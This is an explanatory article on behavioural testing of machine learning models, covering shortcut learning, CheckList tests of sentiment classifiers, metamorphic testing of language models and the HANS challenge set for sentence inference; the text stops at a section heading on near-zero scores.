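# Testing whether machine learning models have learned the concepts they are expected to learn

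## What it means to test a model for a concept

A machine learning model is a program that gets its rules from examples instead of from a programmer. Its developers usually judge it by held-out accuracy, the share of correct answers on data that comes from the same source as the training data but was not used in training. Behavioural testing checks a single concept, meaning a rule or distinction that the model should apply to new inputs, such as negation or who did what to whom. The tester chooses inputs that call for that concept and looks only at the model's outputs. Software engineers have long tested programs this way, and machine learning researchers adopted the practice because models with high held-out accuracy kept making elementary mistakes.

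Sentiment classifiers label a text as positive, negative or neutral, and on the usual benchmarks, models for this task looked about as accurate as people. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested five classifiers on sentences in which "not" cancels a negative word, such as "The food is not poor", and accepted either "positive" or "neutral" as correct. Google's commercial classifier got 54.2% of them wrong, Amazon's 29.4% and Microsoft's 18.8%. Two research models did better, with error rates of 13.2% for the one built on the language model BERT and 2.6% for the one built on its successor, RoBERTa.

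Held-out accuracy can miss such a failure because the sentences are rare. If 2% of reviews contain a cancelled negative, a classifier that misreads every one of them can still score 98%. Held-out data also shares the quirks of the training data, so a model can score well on it by using shortcuts, which are rules that give right answers on most training examples but are not the intended concept. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of image classifiers that recognise cows by the grass around them. The held-out cows stand on grass too, so the score stays high even though the classifiers can fail on a cow on a beach. This problem is harder to fix than rarity, because collecting more pictures of the same sort rarely helps when most cows stand on grass.

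### Testing without a specification

Errors are easier to identify in ordinary software than in machine learning models. *Machine Learning in Production* (Kästner, 2025) gives the example of a function that returns the day after a given date. Its specification defines the right answer for every input, so a single wrong date is a bug, and nobody would accept a version that works for 99% of dates. A model has no such specification. People use machine learning because they cannot write down the rules for, say, finding cancer in a scan, and they expect some wrong answers, so they would not reject a model over one misread scan.

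Kästner would drop the phrase "model bug" and ask how well the model fits its purpose. The survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) keeps the word "bug" and defines it as any imperfection that makes a system depart from its requirements. On either view, somebody has to say what the model should do, and a concept specifies part of that. The lecture slides for Kästner's course, *Model Testing beyond Accuracy*, describe such expectations as partial specifications that need not hold every time. Labeling "The food is not poor" as negative once proves little, but a classifier that gets over half of all such sentences wrong has a problem with negation.

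*Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models* (Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues, 2021) argues that testing should go beyond estimating how often a model errs on some distribution of data, even one that matches the data the model will meet in use. An average gives every example and every kind of mistake the same weight. Errors on people therefore hardly change the score if few of the test pictures show people, and calling a person an animal counts the same as calling a cat a dog. A system with 99% accuracy can still have severe faults in the remaining 1%. The paper recommends testing particular corner cases, prioritized by how much harm each failure would do.

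Testing for concepts is partly a return to older practice. Rostamzadeh and colleagues point to a 1986 proposal to test language systems on both a random sample of inputs and a set of sentences expressing one meaning in different words. They think the success of statistical methods in the 1990s pushed the second kind of test aside, though their paper contains no experiment. Accuracy is still useful. To estimate how many of its customers' reviews the classifier will misread, a company needs to test it on a sample of real reviews, because the 54.2% failure rate on cancelled negatives doesn't measure that.

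### The steps of a hypothesis-driven test

As a toy problem, Geirhos and colleagues trained a three-layer network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In every training picture, the star was at the top right or bottom left, and the moon was at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. But position alone was enough to tell these pictures apart, so testing whether the network had learned what a star looks like requires pictures with a different layout.

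1. Name the concept. In this case it is shape: a star is a star wherever it sits. The choice is seldom this easy, and *Zeno* (2023), which presents a tool for behavioural evaluation, calls deciding what a model should be capable of a central challenge.
2. State a rival explanation. The network may go by position. It may also count white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars.
3. Find inputs on which the concept and the rival predict different outputs. With the training layout, shape, position and pixel count all give the same answers, so no number of such pictures can separate them. A star at the top left does: the shape rule gives "star" and the position rule gives "moon".
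4. Add controls, which are comparisons that close off other explanations. Fresh pictures in the old layout are one: if the network fails on those as well, position is not the trouble. Size needs a control too. Unless the stars and moons cover equal areas, a network that counts pixels will pass the position test with no grasp of shape.
5. Fix what would count as failure before looking at any output. If every star moves to a moon's place and every moon to a star's, the shape rule scores near 100%, the position rule near 0%, and a network that merely guesses about 50%.
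6. Run the test. Geirhos and colleagues used pictures that broke the old layout, and accuracy fell to the level of random guessing.

The result is strong evidence against shape. It is consistent with position, the explanation they give, but a network confused by the unfamiliar layout would score about the same. The full swap in step 5 would distinguish these two explanations, which is a reason to work out the predicted scores before drawing the pictures.

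Testing a model for a concept follows the philosopher Karl Popper's principle of falsifiability, which says that a scientific claim must rule out some possible observation. *Design Principles for Falsifiable, Replicable and Reproducible Empirical ML Research* (2024) puts the hypotheses first and derives the experiments from them. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) warns against the reverse order, which psychologists call HARKing, for "hypothesizing after results are known". A researcher who tries many ideas against a benchmark and then reports the one that worked has not tested a hypothesis. Kästner observes that in practice testers often get their hypotheses from errors they have already seen. That seems harmless as long as they then write new inputs and do not count the old errors as confirmation.

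Testers should interpret a pass as carefully as a failure, because a pass rules out only the alternative explanations they thought of. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to navigate a maze by fine differences in colour, although rats see colour poorly. The rats were actually smelling the paint, and the ability disappeared when the experimenters controlled for smell. Geirhos and colleagues heard this story by word of mouth, so it is better treated as a warning than as data. They also apply Morgan's Canon, a rule of caution from animal psychology, to models. Under this rule, a tester should not credit a model with a high-level ability when a shortcut explains the result well enough.

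### Deciding which answers are right

To decide whether a model has failed a test, someone needs a way to tell a right output from a wrong one. Software testers call this the test oracle. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) gives the example of a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. The function returns "false" for 1900, and the calendar rule confirms that this is correct. For most real programs, nobody has the right answers in advance, and working them out by hand takes a lot of work. This is called the oracle problem. One way around it is to use a metamorphic relation, which is a required relation between the outputs for two related inputs. A tester can check it without knowing the right output for either input. In one of Kästner's examples, cropping a scanner's identification label out of a cancer scan should leave the prediction unchanged, whether or not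 the patient has cancer. Two of the three test types in CheckList, the method introduced in *Beyond Accuracy*, work this way.

An oracle for a concept often depends on a judgement about wording. Kästner also gives a relation under which replacing "is" with "is not" must reverse the sentiment, so if a model rates "The food is poor" as negative, it must rate "The food is not poor" as equally positive. Ribeiro and colleagues also accept a neutral answer, which would fail under Kästner's relation. Both oracles rest only on a speaker's sense of English. *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* (2021) notes more generally that many of the properties people want from a model are hard to specify formally and take domain knowledge to judge. Mughal and Bilal suggest asking what one would point to in defending a verdict.

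### Where to place the blame

Even with a sound oracle, a failed test does not show what caused the failure. The fault could lie in the model instance, its training data, its model class or the test.

A model instance is one trained network with its own weights. Training usually starts from random weights, so two runs of the same training procedure can learn different rules. *Model Testing beyond Accuracy* notes that many models reach similar accuracy, and that accuracy may not distinguish those with the right abstractions from those with shortcuts. If an instance fails a test but most copies retrained on the same data from new random weights pass it, the failure is specific to that instance.

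If all the copies fail, the cause is probably something they share. The training data is responsible if changing it, with everything else held fixed, removes the failure. For the star network, the change would be to add stars at the top left and moons at the top right. Geirhos and colleagues report that this kind of change has worked on real image classifiers, which relied less on surface texture after training on altered pictures.

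A model class is the set of all models that share an architecture or a way of training. To attribute a failure to the class, a tester must show that the failure persists across new models from that class and varied data, and that it disappears when the class changes. The toy problem provides a hint of such evidence. The star network was fully connected, so it learned separate weights for each position in the picture. Geirhos and colleagues note in a footnote that a convolutional network could not have taken the position shortcut, because it applies the same small filters everywhere.

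So either new data or a new architecture should fix the star network's failure. The shortcut needed both a layout that gave position away and a network able to use it, so it makes little sense to treat only one of them as the cause. A tester can establish which changes repair the model, but outsiders who cannot retrain a commercial system cannot do even that. The five sentiment classifiers differ in data, weights and probably architecture, so the spread from 2.6% to 54.2% shows that the failure can be avoided but not which of these differences avoids it.

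A model may also fail because of how it is tested. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, its expression on one occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies this distinction to argue that a single test result cannot establish whether a model has or lacks a capacity. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024), Hu and Frank measured the same abilities, including analogical reasoning and grammaticality judgement, with more and less demanding methods. Models scored lower with the more demanding methods, and the gap was widest for models with fewer parameters and less training data. If a model does better when the same knowledge is tested in an easier way, that is some reason to attribute its lower score to the test. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) describes one such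 case, in which asking a model to state whether a sentence is grammatical adds a task unrelated to knowing the grammar.

This defence is easy to abuse, since some outside factor can excuse almost any failure. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) reasonably proposes that one may still credit a model with the capability if some other explanation of the failure is better than the capability's absence. Its example is the once-notorious inability of language models to count the letters in "strawberry". Such models receive text in chunks, perhaps "str", "aw" and "berry", rather than as individual letters. This explanation can be tested, because it predicts that spelling the word out letter by letter should help. An excuse that predicts nothing leaves the claim that the model has the capability unfalsifiable. Good performance can also mislead, as *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) notes,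 because high accuracy does not imply competence where the testers have not controlled for shallow heuristics.

Construct validity, a term from psychology, is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for large language models and found that 53.4% of the articles presented any evidence of construct validity. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. In 21.1% of the benchmarks, models had to answer in a structured format such as JSON, which a model can get wrong even when it knows the answer. Poor validity can also make a model look more capable than it is. Bean and colleagues point out that a mathematics exam for students without calculators uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score on it would not predict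 performance on larger numbers. They recommend remedies similar to experimental controls, such as measuring the formatting skill separately and allowing retries.

Fault localisation is a more detailed search than attribution. In software engineering, it means finding the part of a program most likely to be responsible for a failure. The tester runs many tests, records which lines of code each one executes, and gives every line a suspiciousness score, which is higher for lines that are more active in failing runs and less active in passing ones. Researchers have tried the same method on neural networks, scoring neurons instead of lines. A programmer can read a suspicious line, which was written for a purpose, and see the mistake. This doesn't work for a neuron, because nobody wrote it or can say what it should have done. The fault may also be outside the network. *Machine Learning Testing*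 lists the data, the learning program and the underlying software framework as places where a bug may occur, and a search confined to neurons would not examine any of them.

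## Sentiment analysis: CheckList and tests borrowed from software engineering

Ribeiro and colleagues used CheckList to build a large set of tests, one of which consists of sentences such as "The food is not poor." CheckList is a procedure that takes testers through many concepts in turn, so that they do not rely only on the weaknesses that come to mind. Like other behavioural tests, it works even on commercial systems whose owners keep the training data and weights secret.

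### Capabilities and test types

A tester begins by drawing a table whose rows are capabilities, CheckList's word for broad areas of language skill. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest ten: vocabulary, synonyms and antonyms, robustness to typos and other irrelevant changes, names of people and places, fairness, the order of events, negation, coreference (whom "he" or "she" refers to), semantic roles (who did what to whom) and logic. They expect testers to add rows for their own task. The columns are three types of test, and the tester tries to write at least one test for every cell where that makes sense.

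A minimum functionality test is a set of short sentences with known answers. It is modeled on the unit test, which programmers use to check one small piece of a program at a time. For example, a model must label "I didn't love the food" as negative. The sentences are deliberately easy, so a model that has learned the concept should rarely get them wrong.

An invariance test changes a detail that should not matter and checks that the prediction stays the same. In one test tweet, the writer asks an airline to be the first to fly to Cuba. Replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" should not change the predicted sentiment, whatever it was. Ribeiro and colleagues counted a failure only when the predicted label changed and the probability moved by more than 0.1, so that tiny shifts near a decision boundary would not count.

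A directional expectation test changes a detail that should affect the output and specifies which way the output may move. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet aimed at an airline must not make the predicted sentiment more positive, though this test also tolerates an increase of up to 0.1.

### Metamorphic relations

Invariance and directional tests come from metamorphic testing, which Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed in *Metamorphic Testing* (1998) as a way around the oracle problem. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. In a large network, confirming that a route is the shortest is about as hard as finding it. But if every link runs both ways, the shortest distance from x to y must equal the shortest distance from y to x, so the tester can run the program in both directions and compare the results. If the distances differ,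 the program has a bug, but matching distances don't prove that it is correct, since both may be wrong.

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, define a metamorphic relation as an implication. If f is the program and x₁, …, xₙ are two or more inputs, the relation has the form

R(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ S(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)).

If two inputs stand in relation R, their outputs must stand in relation S. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) gives the example of a function f that squares its input: if x₂ = −x₁, then f(x₂) = f(x₁). For the airline tweets, R is "x₂ is x₁ with a different place name" and S is again equality. In the directional test, S is an inequality: the probability of "positive" can be at most 0.1 higher for x₂ than for x₁.

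Any violation of the relation for squaring is a bug, because that relation is a theorem, whereas the relation for place names is a judgement about English that can be wrong for a particular sentence. Invariance tests also fail to catch a classifier that labels every text "positive", because its output never changes. A tester therefore needs some tests with known answers as well.

### From one template to a failure rate

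Writing hundreds of sentences by hand is slow, so CheckList generates them from templates. One template for negation is "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}." The tester supplies a list for each slot, and the software forms every combination. The negations "didn't" and "can't say I", the verbs "love" and "like", and the things "food", "flight" and "service" give 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 sentences. Lists of twenty entries each would give 8,000. The model should classify every sentence as negative, so the tester can assign the same label to all of them.

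The failure rate is the share of sentences a classifier gets wrong, so nine wrong out of the twelve is 75%. Google's classifier failed on 76.4% of the sentences that Ribeiro and colleagues generated from this template. They also used RoBERTa to suggest entries for the lists. For the gap in "I really ... the flight", it gave the verbs "enjoyed", "liked", "loved" and "regret", which the tester then sorted by sentiment.

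Generating many sentences from a template can make a result look more reliable than it is. Suppose a classifier handles "didn't" perfectly and misreads every "can't say I". Its failure rate is 50% with three nouns and still 50% with three thousand, because the extra nouns add almost no information about how it handles negation. If the tester adds a third negation that the classifier handles well, the rate drops to 33% although the classifier hasn't changed. So failure rates from templates are useful mainly for comparing models on identical sentences.

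### Who or what is to blame for the 2020 failures

Ribeiro and colleagues tested the commercial systems in November 2019 and got similar results in April 2020. BERT and RoBERTa were trained on SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews, and had held-out accuracies of 92.7% and 94.8%. The table shows selected failure rates in per cent.

| Test and example | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
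|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral sentence: "The company is Australian." | 0.0 | 7.6 | 4.8 | 94.6 | 81.8 |
| Clearly positive or negative word: "I despised that aircraft." | 4.0 | 15.0 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Place name changed, same prediction expected | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Negative phrase added, no rise expected | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 13.2 |
| Change over time: "I used to hate this airline, although now I like it." | 41.0 | 36.6 | 42.2 | 18.8 | 11.0 |
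| Negated neutral: "This aircraft is not private." | 40.4 | 39.6 | 74.2 | 98.4 | 95.4 |
| Negation at the end: "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| Negation with neutral words in between: "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." | 98.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 74.0 | 30.2 |

On plain neutral sentences, the research models do far worse than the commercial ones. The gap comes from the training labels and the rule used to convert probabilities into labels, and has little to do with language. Ribeiro and colleagues explain that BERT and RoBERTa "were trained on binary labels only". SST-2 has no neutral label, so the testers counted a prediction as neutral when the probability of "positive" lay between one third and two thirds. But a model trained only to choose between two labels has not been taught to give a probability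 in that range to a neutral sentence about an Australian company. The same problem affects the negated neutral sentences, so the research models' failure rates of 98.4% and 95.4% there are not evidence about negation. The commercial systems could return "neutral", as their low failure rates on the plain sentences show, so their failure rates of 39.6% to 74.2% on the negated ones do suggest trouble with "not".

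The oracle for the row with the Tuesday pilot accepts only "negative", whereas the oracle for "The food is not poor" accepts "positive" or "neutral". Someone who wouldn't call a pilot great may have found the pilot average, so "neutral" is a defensible answer, but it counts as a failure when a commercial system gives it. BERT and RoBERTa could rarely answer "neutral", and being forced to choose may have helped them. The published rates do not separate "neutral" answers from "positive" ones.

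Tests with negation at the end of the sentence give clearer evidence. They count both "positive" and "neutral" as correct, so a system fails only by labelling the sentence negative, and the three commercial systems did so at least 90.4% of the time. A classifier might misread a negated sentence because it has not learned the word "awful", and the test of clearly positive and negative words without negation acts as a control for this. Google's classifier failed on only 15.0% of those sentences and the others on 4.0% or less, so failure to learn the words cannot account for most of the errors on negated sentences.

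RoBERTa got 7.2% of these sentences wrong and BERT 84.8%, although both learned sentiment from the same film reviews, so the reviews alone cannot explain BERT's errors. The two models also differ in what they learned from general text beforehand, and chance in training may have played a part, since each column describes a single trained copy. The reviews do contain negation. It occurs in 18% of the SST-2 validation sentences, and BERT classified 91.5% of those correctly and RoBERTa 93.9%. Presumably few of them put the negation at the end or far from the word it cancels. Only retraining on different sentences could confirm whether this contributed to BERT's errors.

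CheckList's fairness test uses sentences such as "I am a black woman." The commercial systems always labelled these sentences neutral, from which Ribeiro and colleagues conclude only that the systems are "not unfair enough to fail these simple tests". BERT always predicted "negative" when the sentence contained "black", "atheist", "gay" or "lesbian", and "positive" for "Asian" and "straight". BERT had to choose between positive and negative because it had no neutral label, but that cannot explain why its choice depended on the group.

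Some apparent model failures are probably errors in the test. CheckList also has a suite for recognizing duplicate questions, in which "Is Sean hurting Ethan?" and "Is Ethan hurting Sean?" should count as different. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023), in *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalization in Behavioral Learning*, found that the released suite labelled such pairs as duplicates, and corrected it. In the original results, RoBERTa failed on 100% of these pairs. It also failed on 100% of pairs like "Is Nicole related to Heather?" and "Is Heather related to Nicole?", which really are duplicates. If the labels had been correct, RoBERTa would have had to distinguish perfectly between the two kinds of relation and still answer wrongly every time. It is more likely that it answered "not duplicate" whenever the names were swapped, and that the faulty label caused its correct answers to be counted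 as failures.

### Two studies with testers

Ribeiro and colleagues also tested whether CheckList helps people who did not invent it. They invited the Microsoft team responsible for the sentiment system to a session of about five hours. The team already had its own benchmarks, including one for negation, and had fixed many errors that customers reported. The researchers did not show the team the tests they had already written. The team thought of about 30 tests and had time to implement about 20. Some covered cases the researchers had missed, such as hashtags like "#IHateYou" and implied negation like "I wish it was good". The team found many bugs it had not known about and said it would adopt the method. There was no comparison group, so five hours of concentrated testing by another method might also have found new bugs.

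The other study did have a comparison group. Eighteen people with some training in language processing, eight from industry and ten from universities, spent two hours testing a BERT model that detects duplicate questions. Six worked without help, six got short descriptions of the capabilities, and six got both the descriptions and the template software. All of them wrote only minimum functionality tests.

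On average, participants without help wrote 5.8 tests each and found 2.2 bugs that they considered worth fixing. Those given the list of capabilities wrote 10.2 tests and found 5.5 such bugs, and those who also had templates wrote 13.5 tests and found 6.2. Participants rated the severity of the bugs they found, which could have inflated the figures, but a rater who had written no tests arrived at nearly the same totals.

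Most of the gain came from the list of capabilities. Templates raised the number of sentences per test from 5 to 198, but people who had them found, on average, less than one extra bug each. With six people in each group, a difference that small could easily be chance. The unaided participants mostly wrote tests for typos, vocabulary and synonyms, and a shortage of ideas about what to test seems to have held them back. Variety within a test also mattered to some extent. Ribeiro and colleagues note that people without templates sometimes tested the right concept, such as negation, but with too few different sentences to find the bug.

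### Training on the tests

Adding similar sentences to the training data is an obvious way to fix such failures, but the model may learn the templates instead of the concept. Testing it on new sentences from the same templates would not reveal this, because they share the same wording. Earlier studies, including the one that introduced HANS, a challenge set for sentence inference, had shown that such training improves performance on the kinds of case it covers. Some, including the HANS study, also tested models on kinds of case left out of training, but only for particular tasks and training methods.

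Luz de Araujo and Roth use the term behavioural learning for training a model on test suites like CheckList's, and they measured how well it generalises. They trained BERT models on CheckList's suites for sentiment, duplicate questions and reading comprehension, each time holding out some of the tests and evaluating the models on those. In one experiment they held out a single functionality, meaning one specific expectation such as "a negated positive statement is negative". In another they held out a whole capability, such as negation, and in a third a whole type of test, such as all invariance tests.

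Their score is the harmonic mean, 2sa/(s + a), of the share of tests passed, s, and the performance on ordinary held-out data, a. It gives a lower score than the arithmetic mean to a model that does well on only one of them. For example, a model that passes every test but gets half the film reviews wrong scores 66.7, whereas the arithmetic mean would be 75.

For sentiment, the average score over all training methods was 86.0 when the tested functionality was missing from training, 78.2 when the whole capability was missing and 69.5 when the type of test was missing. Models always scored higher on functionalities they had trained on than in any of these three cases. So part of the apparent improvement is specific to the training material, which supports the objection.

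Of 24 combinations of training procedure and method, 20 did significantly better on unseen sentiment capabilities than a BERT trained only on reviews, by up to 12.8 points. Only seven improved significantly on duplicate questions, and none did on reading comprehension. Some of the improvement on sentiment may come from learning the set of labels rather than learning about language. The suite has neutral sentences but the film reviews have none, so training on any part of the suite that includes neutral labels could teach BERT to give neutral answers, which would help with neutral sentences in every other part.

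The clearest case of a model learning the test came when Luz de Araujo and Roth trained a BERT model only on invariance and directional tests. A constant answer satisfies every invariance relation, and the model came close to giving one answer for all the film reviews and the opposite answer for all the sentences in the minimum functionality tests. It labelled 95.2% of the reviews negative, when 47.3% were, and 0.3% of the test sentences negative, when 43.4% were.

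They also found a template effect between neighbouring tests. "Is Natalie dating Sophia?" and "Is Sophia dating Natalie?" are duplicates, while "Is Matthew lying to Nicole?" and "Is Nicole lying to Matthew?" are not, even though the two pairs are worded almost identically. Models trained on one kind of pair did very poorly on the other. Models trained on neither kind did better, because they had not learned to associate the wording with a label.

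Mixing ordinary data into the training prevented the worst damage. Models trained first on ordinary data and then on tests alone averaged 67.5 on the ordinary held-out sets of the three tasks, compared with 88.0 when the second stage mixed tests with ordinary data. Even so, Luz de Araujo and Roth advise against training on behavioural tests for now. A developer who does it anyway should keep whole capabilities out of training and test the model on those.

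Their work also exposed a flaw in some directional tests. Several require that adding a word like "somewhat" does not make the model more confident. The BERT model trained on film reviews had an average confidence of 0.97 on the suite, which left almost no room for an increase, so some of these tests were impossible to fail. Confidence is also a poor measure of how strong a sentiment is, because a model can be certain that a review is mildly positive.

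### Language models and false alarms

The 2020 scores are out of date. The companies have had more than six years to change their systems, and many developers now prompt a general language model instead of training a classifier. Terragni points out that a team that needed no labelled data for training usually has none for testing either. Metamorphic relations suit such teams because one relation can check any number of unlabelled inputs. In *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reviewed 93 studies that combine metamorphic testing with large language models. They found that the number of publications began to rise after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 and rose fastest after 2024.

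Cho and colleagues ran the largest experiment. They searched 1,024 papers and collected 191 metamorphic relations for language tasks, 32 of them for sentiment. They implemented 36 of the 191 in a tool called LLMORPH and applied them to GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2 on sentiment, question answering, sentence inference and relation extraction (naming the relation between two people or things in a text). For each task they drew 1,000 inputs from an existing dataset. In total, they made 561,267 comparisons between the output for an original input and the output for an altered one.

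Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *LLMORPH*, gave GPT-4o the sentence "The area in which a glacier forms is called a cirque" and asked which geological features glaciers form. GPT-4o answered "unknown", which is correct because the sentence describes where glaciers form, not what they form. After the paper's tool inserted random spaces into the input, GPT-4o answered "cirque", and the tool reported a violation.

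On average, 18% of the comparisons violated their relation. The rate was 14% for GPT-4, 18% for Llama and 21% for Hermes. It varied much more across relations, from 0% to 80%. The rate was 25% for sentiment analysis, compared with 12% for question answering and 32% for relation extraction.

Many of these violations were false alarms. Cho and colleagues examined more than 900 by hand and judged 62% to be real faults. Multiplying 18% by 62% does not give the true failure rate, because they sampled equally from every combination of model, task and relation instead of in proportion to the number of violations in each. The share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70% depending on the relation and task.

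Faulty alterations were the most common cause of false alarms. A tool that was supposed to add a harmless misspelling changed "capital" to "apitpul" in "What is the capital of Chile?", producing a question that a person might not understand either. Other false alarms came from comparing the outputs. A small language model scored the similarity of free-form texts, and it sometimes scored two phrasings of "I don't know" as different. In relation extraction, a model could be flagged for describing Charles II as the "son" of Charles I in one output and as his "successor" in the other, though both are correct.

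A relation that correctly tests a three-way sentiment classifier can wrongly fail a model that makes finer distinctions. Zheng and colleagues use "The movie is good" and "The movie is excellent" to illustrate a relation under which the label must stay the same. This is reasonable when the labels are positive, neutral and negative. However, LLMORPH requires a numerical score, and "excellent" should score higher than "good". Cho and colleagues note the same problem with changing "great" to "superb".

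Missed errors are the larger limitation. The datasets had labels, so Cho and colleagues could compare the relations' results with the right answers. In about 27% of all comparisons, the model's answer to the original input was wrong but the relation still held, usually because the answer to the altered input was wrong in the same way. In another 10%, the original answer was wrong and the relation failed, so the relations caught only about a quarter of the wrong original answers. In a further 11%, the relation failed although the original answer was right, which often points to a fault that the labels alone would have missed.

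Randomness is less of a concern than one might expect. When Cho and colleagues reran 99,099 violations nine more times, the relation failed in at least six of the ten runs for 62% of them, and in all ten for 28%. A single violation is weak evidence about a model, but a high rate over thousands of inputs is unlikely to result from chance in sampling.

Metamorphic testing is therefore better at detecting change than at measuring a concept. Terragni recommends that teams write five to ten relations for their own system and run them whenever the model or the prompt changes. If the false alarms stay roughly constant, a jump in the failure rate signals that something has got worse, but it does not show the cause, which may lie in billions of weights that the team never trained.

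### Humanity's First Exam

The models in the LLMORPH experiment are also several generations old. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) is a test for current models that loosely resembles CheckList. It has 544 questions that most people find easy, some with pictures, in 20 categories that each target one skill. In one question, the model must name the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign. In another, it must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them.

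Each family of four questions consists of a seed question and three variations on it. This is close to an invariance test, except that each question has a known answer, so a model cannot pass by being consistently wrong. Other benchmarks, such as GSM-Symbolic for grade-school arithmetic, also vary their questions, and some repeat them. Kelly and colleagues know of no earlier benchmark that both varies and repeats questions for basic tasks with text and images.

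The five best of the 18 models they tested answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to answer every variation in a family correctly on every try, the average for these five fell to 85.8%, with scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. GPT-6.2 Astra had the top score, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. Weaker models' scores fell much further. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

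Part of the drop comes from requiring several correct answers instead of one. A model that errs at random on 3% of its answers will get four in a row right only 88.5% of the time (0.97⁴ ≈ 0.885). A lower score under the stricter rule therefore does not by itself show that the variations confused the model, but it does matter to anyone who wants to leave the model unsupervised. The five best models reached 100% on the lenient score, which requires only one success among several attempts. This suggests that they can do the task in each family but not reliably, although several attempts also give a guess more chances to be right.

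Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question only if at least one of five models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI got it wrong at least once in four tries, and only if a failure would look absurd to a person. Because the exam is a collection of known weak spots, a 3% error rate on it does not mean that models get 3% of easy questions wrong. The variations partly make up for this selection by testing whether an error on one question extends to similar ones. Kelly and colleagues have published only about a fifth of the questions, which makes it harder for developers to train on the rest.

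Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with perception than with text. A model that miscounts the mugs without steam may interpret "without" correctly but fail to detect the steam. To tell whether perception or negation caused the error, a tester could describe the same scene in words. If the model then counts correctly, the fault is in its perception.

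## Sentence inference: the HANS test of three suspected shortcuts

CheckList tests many concepts. HANS, published a year earlier, is a challenge set, a collection of test inputs built to expose one suspected weakness. The researchers suspected that models judge whether one sentence follows from another by looking at the words the two share, and they worked out which mistakes this would cause.

The task is natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a conclusion, and decides how the second relates to the first. Researchers usually call the conclusion the "hypothesis", but that is easier to confuse with a tester's hypothesis. The premise entails the conclusion if the conclusion must be true whenever the premise is. For instance, "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge". The premise may also contradict the conclusion, and if it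 does neither, the right label is "neutral". For years the usual training set was MNLI, which has 392,702 pairs from many kinds of text, with conclusions written by crowd workers.

### Three predicted shortcuts

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, predicted that models trained on MNLI would answer "entailment" for three bad reasons:

- Lexical overlap: every word of the conclusion also occurs in the premise. A model that goes by this will say that "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The doctor paid the actor".
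- Subsequence: the conclusion is an unbroken run of words from the premise. "The doctor near the actor danced" would then entail "The actor danced".
- Constituent: the conclusion is a complete grammatical unit of the premise, such as a clause. "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would then entail "The artist slept".

Each shortcut is a special case of the one before it. A model might learn them because all three often give the right answer. In the MNLI training set, 2,158 pairs support the overlap shortcut and 261 contradict it, so a model that always answers "entailment" when the words overlap completely is right on 89% of these pairs. The counts are 1,274 to 72 for subsequences and 1,004 to 58 for constituents.

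A model can get 133 of the 261 counterexamples right by using another shortcut. In these pairs, the premise contains a negation that the conclusion lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care", so the model can answer "contradiction" whenever a negation disappears. That leaves 128 pairs out of almost 400,000, and a model that gets them all wrong loses practically no accuracy.

McCoy and colleagues also suspected these shortcuts because of how models are built. A bag-of-words model represents the words of a sentence without their order, so it can use little besides word overlap. A model that reads words in sequence might rely on subsequences, and one that uses a grammatical tree might rely on constituents.

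### Templates and controls

HANS has 30 templates, ten for each shortcut. The shortcut gives the right answer in five of the ten and the wrong answer in the other five. Each template produced 1,000 pairs, for 30,000 in total. A model that follows the shortcuts should get nearly all the pairs right in the half where they work and nearly all wrong in the other half. A model that picked one of the three labels at random would get about a third of the entailed pairs right and two thirds of the rest.

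The second figure is so high because HANS merges "contradiction" and "neutral" into "not entailed". It merges them because the distinction was often unclear. For example, if the judge helped the actor, "the actor helped the judge" could be labeled a contradiction, or neutral because the actor may also have helped the judge. Training the models on merged labels from the start gave similar results, so the merging does not explain their errors.

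HANS rules out plausibility as an explanation for a model's answers. A model could reject "The book read the student" because it is absurd, without working out whether it follows from "The student read the book". HANS therefore uses nouns and verbs that still make sense when the subject and object are swapped, such as doctors, lawyers and actors who see or help one another.

As the other control, McCoy and colleagues used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in the MNLI training set in each construction the test requires. If "believed" appeared in training only with a person after it, a model could hardly learn that "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" does not entail "The doctor believed the lawyer". The researchers also excluded pairs that fit a narrower shortcut from the tests of a broader one, so that a failure attributed to overlap could not be due to the subsequence shortcut.

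### Near-zero scores

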